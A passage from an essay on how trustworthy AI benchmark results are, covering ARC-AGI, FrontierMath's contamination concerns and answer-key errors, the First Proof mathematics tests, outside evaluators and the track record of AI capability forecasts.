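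| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 120 semi-private, 120 private | 24% (best competition entry, 2025) | 72.9% (a system built on commercial models, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 55 semi-private, 55 private | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The two ARC-AGI-2 scores come from different hidden sets. The competition entry also cost about $0.20 per puzzle, while the system in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) cost $38.99, nearly 200 times as much. The gap between the scores is therefore not evidence that the semi-private set leaked.

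Keeping test questions secret doesn't stop a model from learning about the test from public material. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report an example in *ARC Prize 2025*. When they tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, its written reasoning referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses those colours, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. The model had almost certainly learned from a lot of ARC material. This doesn't suggest that anyone leaked the private puzzles, because the public ones use the same colours. Chollet and colleagues can't say how much the familiarity helped or whether Google intended it.

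A developer can train a model for the private puzzles without seeing them, by making millions of similar ones. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the method. The developer asks a model to invent puzzles in the same style and solve them, checks the solutions with a program, trains the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeats. After enough rounds, a private puzzle will probably resemble something the model has practised. The model does become better at these puzzles, but its score is then weaker evidence that it can handle unfamiliar problems, which is what ARC-AGI is supposed to measure.

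The foundation therefore changed the format for ARC-AGI-3, which consists of small video games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal. Only 25 of the 135 games are public, and the foundation deliberately made the private ones different from them. The score for a level depends on the number of actions the player takes. If a typical successful human needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI gets (10/100)², or 1%.

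The new format remained difficult for AI for about six months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, in which it had to carry its own written notes from one turn to the next. It scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between turns. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% figure. A prediction that no AI would pass 90% in 2026 would be wrong only if scores from the second harness counted.

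Before the launch, ARC Prize predicted that AI would need substantially more actions than people, even in games it could finish. ARC Prize now reports that this hypothesis failed, because with the more generous harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

It is hard to tell whether a semi-private set has leaked. ARC Prize monitors the gap between public and semi-private scores because developers can train on the public tasks, so a narrowing gap may mean that the semi-private ones have leaked. But the gap also narrows when a model gets close to 100% on both sets. In its ARC-AGI-3 launch paper, ARC Prize described the public games as easier than the private ones, but in its current testing policy it describes them as harder than the semi-private games. Until it is clear which set is harder, a gap in either direction is difficult to interpret.

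### FrontierMath and OpenAI

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of 300 original mathematics problems ranging from hard undergraduate level to early research. The leading models solved less than 2% of them. According to henry (2026), *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, the mathematician Terence Tao called the research-level problems extremely difficult and thought the hardest might be beyond AI for several years.

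In December, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored just over 25%. It then came out that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Fortune (2025) reports that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known this, and that Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised. Epoch AI had needed permission from OpenAI to disclose the company's involvement, and got it only shortly before the o3 announcement.

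OpenAI's access to the answers mattered more than its funding. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owned the 300 problems and had the solutions to all but a set of 50, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch AI was still finalising that set at the time of publication. OpenAI had also run the o3 test itself, on 180 of the problems. Outsiders could not rule out that OpenAI had trained o3 on the answers, though none of this shows that it did. In the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, one participant argued that OpenAI should promise in writing how it would use the problems, because breaking a written promise would carry more legal risk than breaking a verbal one.

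Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* later compared GPT-5.4 Pro's performance on problems whose solutions OpenAI had with its performance on problems Epoch AI had held out.

| Problems | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions held by Epoch AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 (the original set) | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 (harder problems added in 2025) | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

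If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, the model should have done better on the problems in the first column. It did on the original set but not on Tier 4, and Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. The Tier 4 comparison is also too small to detect a moderate advantage from seeing the solutions. With 28 problems in one group and 20 in the other, chance could easily produce a gap of 25 percentage points.

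AI systems made the most progress on Tier 4. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its problems by doing a few weeks of research and turning the result into a question whose answer a computer can check. When Epoch AI released the tier in July 2025, AI systems had solved three of the 50 problems across all attempts, and Epoch AI suggested on its website that some might take AI decades to solve.

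| Date | Model | Tier 4 score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best model at launch | about 5% |
| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% (6 of 48 private problems) |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% (9 of 48) |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% (18 of 48) |
| June 2026, corrected version | Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% (37 of 41) |
| September 2026, corrected version | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% (40 of 41) |

OpenAI's access cannot explain this rise. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, including five of the 20 that OpenAI had never seen. Anthropic, which had no access to the solutions, reached 90.2% with Fable 5. By September 2026, AI had solved every remaining Tier 4 problem at least once, including the held-out ones.

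Some of the solutions took shortcuts. GPT-5.4 Pro apparently found a 2011 paper that the problem's author didn't know about, which let it skip much of the intended work. But Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that GPT-6 Astra's solution was fairly close to his own, while earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts.

### How much can 50 questions show?

Secret questions are expensive, so hidden sets tend to be small. If a model gets a fraction p of n questions right, the standard error of its score is

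√(p(1 − p)/n).

A score of 50% on 50 questions has a standard error of 7.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction, from 36% to 64%. Epoch AI's reported score for Gemini 3 Pro, 19% with a standard error of 6 points, is consistent with the same calculation.

This matters most to someone whose prediction has a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 90% and a model would get 85% of all questions of that kind right. On a 50-question test, it has about a 22% chance of reaching the threshold by luck. On 200 questions, the chance falls to about 3%. (If the prediction is only about those particular 50 questions, the choice of questions doesn't matter, but a model's answers can still vary from one run to the next.)

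The formula works poorly for scores near 100%. A better method gives a range from about 87% to nearly 100% for GPT-6 Astra's score of 40 out of 41. Astra solved three more problems than Fable 5, which is weak evidence that it is better at this kind of mathematics, even if it solved every problem that Fable 5 did.

ARC Prize's rules for verifying entries seem to allow too little for chance differences between test sets. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation accepts a new score if the public and semi-private results are within 3 points of each other. Each set has 120 puzzles. If the sets were independent random samples, a system that solves 70% of such puzzles without cheating would still get scores more than 3 points apart about 60% of the time. The foundation matched the sets for difficulty, which should help, but 3 points is still very strict.

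### Mistakes that outsiders can't find

Readers of a public benchmark can report wrong answers, but few people could do that for FrontierMath, and many of its answers were wrong. According to henry, OpenAI found more errors than expected while testing its models, and Epoch AI then began an audit. Epoch AI used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to flag suspicious problems, which mathematicians then checked. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

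The final count of flawed problems was higher. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a corrected version, released on 12 June 2026, that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. If the errors had made the marking wrong on all 19, a mathematician who answered every problem correctly would have scored only 62% on the old Tier 4.

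Part of the jump from 38% to 90% may therefore come from the corrections, although Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also reports a significant increase in ability. A sceptic who bet in 2025 that no model would pass 70% on Tier 4 might have won because secrecy had kept errors in the answer key hidden.

The audit may also have missed some errors, because AI models are good at spotting a wrong answer when they disagree with it but won't flag one when they make the same mistake. Errors can persist in published problems too. One of the ten public problems from the original set had a wording mistake that Epoch AI corrected only in January 2026, about eleven months after the date on that public set. Several models had been giving the right answer to the question as written.

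The errors also make forecasts about FrontierMath harder to judge. In October 2025, a newsletter listed on Epoch AI's *AI in math* estimated that the models of the time could solve less than 70% of the benchmark. Between them, they had solved 57% of it at least once. Errors in the answer key probably account for some of this apparent limit.

Traders on Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* at one point gave only a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more by the end of 2026, and thought 60–80% much more likely. That was sensible for the old version of the test, on which 90% may have been impossible. But the market's rules also count an updated version of comparable difficulty, so the traders should have allowed for a repaired test. An Epoch AI researcher did better in a podcast the organization released in January 2026. The researcher extrapolated the trend and suggested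 that FrontierMath would probably be saturated "by the end of next year". Tier 4 reached that point even sooner, in September 2026. Tao's estimate of "several years" and Epoch AI's of "decades" were both far too long.

### Tests that need no secrets

Some tests don't need hidden questions. In the Blocks World prediction given earlier, a program generates random problems after the deadline, so nobody can train on them in advance. Anyone can inspect the program. This works for puzzles that a computer can generate and check, but a computer can't easily generate good questions about a novel.

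Unsolved problems are another option, because nobody has an answer to leak. On 1 September 2026, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 open problems from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, so a computer can check the result. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra did best, solving two problems (3%).

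Anyone can check unsolved math problems for mistakes, which avoids FrontierMath's main weakness. But once someone publishes a proof, the problem is useless for testing later models. A low score is also hard to interpret, because human mathematicians haven't solved the problems either.

### Committing to a threshold without showing the examples

Many critics worry that developers will train on any example they name. Keeping the test secret lets critics say what score would prove them wrong without giving developers the questions. For example, a critic might believe that language models can't keep track of what each character in a story knows. The critic writes 200 short stories, each with a question, asks several ordinary readers to answer the questions, and removes any that most readers get wrong. The critic then publishes three samples, a description of the rest, and a statement such as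 "If any model on public sale by the end of 2027 answers 90% of these correctly, I was wrong."

The critic also publishes a hash of the full file, which includes the answers and a long random string, and states that no other file counts. A referee reads the questions in confidence and checks that the answers are right and that the hidden stories resemble the samples. After the deadline, the referee tests the models under terms that forbid the provider to keep the questions, or on independent computers if the weights are public. The critic then releases the file so that anyone can check the hash and dispute the marking.

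Developers could still train on thousands of stories like the three samples, as they can with ARC puzzles. The critic has to decide beforehand whether success after such training would count. It should count if the claim is that language models *can't* do the task, because a model that has learned to do it on new stories can do it. A critic who means that models can't do it without special training has to say so in the prediction, and will need a way to find out how the developer trained the model.

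## Who should run the test and check the result?

Keeping the questions secret does little good if a developer runs the test and chooses which answers to publish. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of proving each of ten theorems on any one attempt. An outsider who asks about each theorem once can expect three correct proofs. A developer who makes four independent attempts at each and publishes the best can expect seven or eight, because the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. The developer also needs someone who can recognise a correct proof, and in research mathematics that may take an expert.

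Adamczewski and Bloom repeat four complaints that Terence Tao made in a 2026 lecture about announcements of AI results in mathematics. Companies announce their successes but not their failures, which gives the public "a numerator without a denominator". They often don't disclose how many attempts they made or what those attempts cost. Outsiders can't tell how much mathematicians guided the model, or how much of the solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody systematically compares different models on the same problems. They argue that a benchmark with fixed problems, a fixed budget and a published harness addresses all of these complaints except the one about overlap with the literature.

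A developer can also choose favourable settings without breaking any rule. GPT-6 Astra, for example, got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 in different harnesses.

### First Proof's first batch

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, tests AI on small theorems that mathematicians have proved but not yet published. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted the first ten problems and gave participants about a week to solve them. The rules barred human mathematical input, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. But participants ran their own systems, and nobody verified that they had followed this rule. Nobody formally graded the answers either, though mathematicians discussed them on a message board.

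OpenAI used a model it was still training. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising, and asked it to expand or clarify some proofs after experts had commented. For some problems, they picked the best of a few attempts. OpenAI concedes that this process was "not as clean as we would like in a properly controlled evaluation". Its chief scientist at first said that six of the ten proofs had a high chance of being correct. OpenAI later withdrew one of the six and put the number at at least five.

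Google DeepMind followed a stricter procedure with its mathematics agent, Aletheia. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, report that they pasted in the problems unchanged and did not edit the answers. They ran two versions of the agent. By their own assessment, one solved four problems and the other solved five, but they reported six because they counted the better answer to each problem. On three problems only one of the two answers was good, so the total depended on who chose between them. Feng and colleagues admit that they drew on their own expertise, and note that letting experts choose among many attempts offers a "potentially huge performance advantage" that has little to do with what the AI can do.

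Google DeepMind also found its own graders, some of them partly affiliated with Google. On Problem 8, five of the seven experts accepted the proof. None of the seven found an error, and they largely agreed about the mathematics, but they disagreed about whether a proof with some sketchy steps was "publishable after minor revisions", the standard that Feng and colleagues had adopted.

The organisers had tried public models and got only two correct proofs, one for a problem whose proof turned out to be nearly identical to an existing one. The lists from OpenAI and Google DeepMind together cover eight problems. Better unreleased models, extra attempts or expert help might explain the difference, but nobody outside the companies could tell which.

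### The second batch

For the second batch, the organisers set up a nonprofit foundation and ran every test themselves (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Each system received ten unpublished problems at once and had 24 hours to answer them, with no further human input. The organisers accepted only models that anyone could use and harnesses built on such models, and they promised to publish the answers, the logs and the harness code.

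Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that the First Proof team turned down offers to test companies' internal models. This makes the results useful to mathematicians, who can't use internal models anyway, but the results can't support a claim about what the best existing AI can't do.

Before choosing the problems, the organisers had the problems' authors try them on several weaker models, including standard versions of GPT-5.5, with a limit of 30 minutes. They dropped two problems, one because a model immediately reduced it to a known result and one because a model found a paper from which the answer followed quickly. These weaker models solved none of the remaining ten. This makes the test harder than a random sample of research problems, though dropping two problems can't have changed the scores much. If ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had also solved both discarded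 problems, its score would have risen from 5 out of 10 (50%) to 7 out of 12 (58%). The organisers had also asked for problems that needed a nonstandard insight, which may have affected the scores more.

About 30 mathematicians graded the answers, mostly over two days at Harvard. The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names, and two or three referees read each answer. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. To avoid another argument like the one over Problem 8, the organisers told referees to classify a mathematical gap as minor only if they were confident that a specialist could fix it without anyone having to review the correction.

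| System | Main model | Passing answers | Cost | Cost per passing answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 of 9 | $3,186 | $531 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $4,799 | $960 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 | $23 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | $1,014 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing answer. ProofCouncil produced only nine answers because errors on OpenAI's servers stopped it from answering Problem 6. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved that problem, so ProofCouncil, which uses the same model, would probably have solved it too. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports scores of "six or seven" for ProofCouncil and "four to five" for ChatGPT, because some answers were borderline.

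One of ProofCouncil's passes shows how much the referees had to decide. Problem 3 asks for which probabilities p a certain inequality about weighted coin flips always holds. The human authors proved it only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil missed that range, but it proved the inequality for values such as 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 and found counterexamples for most larger values of p. Neither answer is complete. The referees reasonably passed ProofCouncil's answer because its mathematics was correct and partly new, but a stricter judge could have failed it.

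Some wrong answers would have fooled most readers. For Problem 4, ChatGPT deduced the result in a few lines from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth, but the paper contains no such theorem. For Problem 5, it misquoted a result, and Abouzaid and colleagues say a non-expert would have trouble spotting the error. Referees also noticed that the systems tended to write out routine steps in detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones.

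The test can't support Nature's report that the models "didn't live up to the problem-solving skills of top mathematicians". It included only problems that a mathematician had already solved, so the humans were bound to score ten out of ten. A fair comparison would give mathematicians who had never seen the ten problems the same 24 hours to solve them.

First Proof's organisers asked for donations from companies whose systems they were considering testing, and OpenAI and Anthropic both donated. The money paid for creating the problems and grading the answers, including modest research funding for the referees, but none went to the editors or directors. A donor could still hope for a favourable verdict. The referees didn't know which system had written each answer, but the editors did, and they made the final decisions. The best protection is that the editors published the answers, the referees'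 reports and their own reasoning, so anyone can check whether the verdicts match the reports.

### The third batch

First Proof tested five systems in early October 2026 on problems with human proofs of up to 12 pages. This time, referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and an answer counted as correct if it scored 0.5 or above. If a wrong proof scores −1 and a right one scores 1, submitting a proof raises a system's score on average only if the proof is more likely to be right than wrong.

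First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the systems and their models. The full set of scores also appears in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), a paper from the developers of another mathematics harness.

| System | Main model | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with help from Claude and Gemini models | 9 |
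| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3, with five problems left unanswered |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 0 |

At least one system solved each of the ten problems. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more than in the previous batch. The cost of running OpenAI's model fell from $117 to $36, and ProofCouncil's fell from about $3,200 to $1,888. The comparison between systems is imperfect because only GPT-6 Astra, ProofCouncil and MerLean ran with web search. Siege submitted solutions to only five problems and got three right, so its total also partly reflects how selectively it submitted.

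The developers of the other harness, Ansatz, later ran it on the same ten problems and reported nine solved, the same number as ProofCouncil, but under easier conditions. Ansatz had solved eight when its time ran out, and solved the ninth after the developers lifted the limit. A language model then graded the results by comparing Ansatz's conclusions with the published answers, without reviewing the proofs. The developers disclose all of this, and they checked the logs to confirm that the system had made no web searches. But a reader who saw only "9 out of 10" for both systems would think they had been tested under the same conditions.

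Language models cannot yet dependably replace the referees. *QEDBench* (2026) compared AI and human grading of university-level proofs and found that some AI judges were too generous, in one case by up to 0.36 on average. For comparison, human graders gave the best model's proofs 0.91. Ansatz's developers let a version of their system approve its own intermediate results on the second batch. A fresh verifier then rejected 20 of the 206 results it re-examined. The developers had not picked those 206 at random, so the 10% rejection rate is not an estimate of the overall error rate.

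### Mossel's refutability gap

In *The Refutability Gap*, the mathematician Elchanan Mossel (2026) argues that many claims of AI discovery aren't scientific because they fail Popper's test, since outsiders can't reproduce them. Nobody can search the training data to see whether a "new" result was already there, perhaps in another language. Companies keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat an experiment. Researchers seldom publish the whole conversation with the model, which would show how many of the ideas were their own. They also seldom report failed attempts or what they could have done without AI.

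Mossel therefore wants four things to be public: the training algorithm, the training data with a tool for searching it, the model, and the full transcript of the conversation.

Mossel is right that all this would help, but a claim can be refutable without it. "This model will solve at least five of the next ten problems you give it" is refutable even if everything about the model's training is secret. First Proof tested very similar claims. Its problems had no published solutions, so the organisers didn't need to search the training data for them. Kimi K3, the only model in the third batch with public weights, came closest to meeting Mossel's demand for a public model, and its system solved none of the problems.

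The objection is more serious when a company announces something a model has already done. The company usually makes three claims at once, each needing different evidence: that the proof is correct, that it is new, and that the AI found it without human ideas.

A proof in Lean is enough to establish correctness, no matter who wrote it or how. Someone still has to confirm that the theorem in the Lean file is the intended one, since a small mistake in translating it could leave a much easier problem. Anyone who knows the subject and can read Lean can check this without a transcript.

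Whether a proof is new depends on what has already been published. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a Lean proof by an AI system called Aristotle and calls the problem the first from the Erdős collection that an AI solved autonomously. It adds that nobody had found an earlier solution "as of the date of this writing". One older paper with the same result would refute the claim of novelty, and the search for such a paper would be more thorough if the training data were public. However, a model can also combine known techniques in a new way, as mathematicians do, and searching the data can't determine how much of that counts as discovery.

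Mossel's demand is strongest for claims about autonomy. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis leaves no doubt that the theorem is true, but it can't show how much of the work was Claude's rather than Alpöge's. Without a full transcript, an outsider can't catch a false account of who had the ideas.

OpenAI's release of hundreds of mathematical results in October 2026 partly met Mossel's demands. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) explains that the release covers 372 of about 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave its model. Because OpenAI disclosed the total, readers can calculate a success rate of about 9%, or about 6% if they count only the 63% of results that solve the whole problem. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42% of the results. OpenAI said that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results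 on major math problems*). But it published the prompts for only ten, so outsiders can't check that statement for the other 362.

### Outside evaluators

First Proof tests only whether AI can prove mathematical statements that someone else has chosen. Other organisations test a wider range of abilities, including dangerous ones, and depend on AI companies in different ways.

METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon estimates, has tested several leading models before their release. It relies on donations and says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free access and computing credits. This access creates some dependence, because a company that dislikes a report can withhold its next model. Confidentiality terms can also give a company some control over what a tester publishes. When METR published its report on GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed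 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required the right to review and approve the text.

Epoch AI has a more direct conflict of interest, since OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. Epoch has since published comparisons that could have embarrassed OpenAI, such as GPT-5.4 Pro's results on problems whose solutions OpenAI could see and on problems whose solutions it couldn't. These comparisons are some evidence that Epoch is independent, but readers shouldn't have to infer an evaluator's independence from the results it publishes.

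The British government's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have both tested models before release under voluntary agreements. The American body, then called the AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Government testers can draw on classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that a nonprofit wouldn't see, but for the same reason they can't publish everything they find. Taxpayers fund both bodies, so they don't need the companies' money, although they may work for ministers who want those companies to invest.

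Miles Brundage, who made the bet with Marcus, launched a nonprofit called AVERI in January 2026 to promote independent audits of leading AI companies. AVERI focuses on what such audits should involve and does not sell them.

An auditor with enough access can certify how a test was done. For example, First Proof can confirm that it gave ChatGPT 5.5 Pro ten problems once each, with a published prompt and the highest reasoning setting, and that referees passed five of the answers. This doesn't guarantee that OpenAI will offer the same model next month, or that the model would do as well on problems from other fields. An evaluator who works only through a company's servers also has to trust the company about which model is answering.

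### When an auditor finds nothing

An auditor will find it much harder to certify that a model *can't* do something than that it can. GPT-6 Astra was the main model in three of the systems in First Proof's third batch. ProofCouncil solved nine problems, Astra with only a prompt solved seven, and MerLean solved four. An auditor who had tested Astra only through MerLean would have seen it fail six times. The other models in ProofCouncil and MerLean may account for part of the difference.

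This objection applies to First Proof's own conclusion about open-weight models. It called such systems "far behind" after testing one model, Kimi K3, in one harness. Referees found major errors in every answer and rated the system below GPT-5.2 Pro, a leading model from December 2025, so Kimi K3 may well be much weaker at research mathematics. But First Proof also notes that the same model can perform very differently in different harnesses. Nobody ran Kimi K3 in ProofCouncil, or GPT-6 Astra in Humanize, so the test can't show how much of the failure was due to the harness.

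Models also fail for practical reasons. In the second batch, ProofCouncil missed a problem because of server errors, and Momus's developers reported that timeouts or similar faults had corrupted at least four of its calls to the model. Ansatz needed more time to solve its ninth problem. A plain language model may reply that an unsolved problem is too hard, and Abouzaid told Scientific American that much of the recent progress came from using other models to check a model's work and make it continue. Spending more doesn't guarantee success. ProofCouncil spent $951 on Problem 4 in the second batch, and the referees rejected its answer.

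A model that fails many times in a row may still succeed occasionally. If it succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.03 and n = 100, that is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. So after 100 failures, an auditor can be fairly confident that the success rate is below 3%, but only for that prompt, harness and budget. If the public then made a million similar attempts, a success rate of 1% would still produce about 10,000 successes. Those successes would matter far more if the task were helping someone make a weapon than if it were solving a harmless puzzle.

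A failure is stronger evidence that a model lacks a capability when someone who wanted it to succeed has had a fair chance to draw out its best performance. First Proof lets developers build the harnesses, while the organisers run them and independent referees grade the answers. Similarly, in the Blocks World prediction, the model's supporters write the prompt and a referee runs the test. An auditor can also raise the computing budget in steps. If the success rate is still zero after a hundredfold increase, insufficient computing is a less likely explanation, though a better harness might still succeed.

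First Proof plans its next batch for January 2027. It will test open-weight systems separately from the leading commercial ones, to find out how they fail.

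## How accurate have forecasts of AI capabilities been?

Forecasts of AI progress have been wrong in both directions. Organised groups of forecasters badly underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics, while executives and enthusiasts predicted human-level AI by dates that passed without it.

### Early benchmark forecasts

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

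| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial version | Classifying images that someone has altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The forecasters had not expected MATH scores to pass 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that was fast.

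The prizes were only about $20 per person per question, so some people may not have tried very hard. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to a group of forecasters with a strong record, and they gave only about a 25% chance that the MATH score would be above 50.3% by 2026.

Almost all of the error on MATH came from one Google model, Minerva, which raised the record from about 7% to 50%. Google published the result on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts came due. If Google had waited one more day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

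Forecasts for the next year were more accurate. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) compares the forecasts he published in July 2022 with the record scores as of June 2023, which were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. He had given a 41% chance to a lower MATH score and a 66% chance to a lower MMLU score, so both results were well within the range he expected. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did, but Hypermind's forecasts for MMLU were again far too low.

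Steinhardt could have been lucky on only two questions, so he also checked his reasoning. He had correctly named most of the sources of improvement but had forgotten that newer models would be trained on more data as well as being larger.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger test began in 2022, when 169 superforecasters and specialists made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group assigned to what happened in AI.

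| Result | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Bad luck is a poor explanation for the superforecasters' errors. If their probabilities were right, the chance of all four results happening was at most 2.3%, the probability they gave the least likely one. The chance would have been about 1 in 32,000 if the results had been independent, but they weren't, because a better language model tends to do better on all of them. For the specialists, the upper limit is 8.6%, so their record is bad but easier to attribute to luck.

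The specialists may have done better on AI because they expected faster progress, not because they knew more about AI. A different group of specialists also expected faster progress than the superforecasters on climate technology. Both groups expected too much progress there, and the specialists were less accurate. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from specialists. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate.

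Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat extending the trend. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. The no-change rule would have been useless for predicting scores on the MATH benchmark.

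### The AI Digest survey for 2025

By the end of 2024, forecasters had several years of benchmark trends to work from. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) describes the survey that Cotra answered, which ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Actual |
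|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning engineering (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
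| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, but some respondents had an easier task because they answered after OpenAI announced o3. The announcement came while the survey was open and raised the best SWE-bench score to 71.7% and the best FrontierMath score to 24%. On Cybench, some respondents were partly predicting what companies would publish, because they expected companies to hide high scores to avoid the scrutiny that a model good at hacking attracts.

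The forecasters' revenue estimates were much too low, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times, which would have produced about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The outdated figure accounts for about 40% of the error, and the rest arose because revenue grew 4.8 times in a year rather than 3.4.

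Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. OpenAI raised all three ratings that could still be scored. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Many respondents had doubted that a model could meaningfully help a non-expert with such weapons. The three forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time.

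This group was unusual in that half of its members expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. They still underestimated revenue by nearly half, as Cotra did.

### Grading "AI 2027"

The scenario "AI 2027" is harder to score, and the estimate that events in 2025 moved at about 65% of the pace it predicted depends on how the results are averaged. The AI Futures Project graded 15 numerical predictions, seven of them about computing power. Averaging within each category first gives a pace of 58–66%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The project prefers the lower figures, even though they make its own record look worse, because it reasonably considers computing power less informative about capabilities.

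| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
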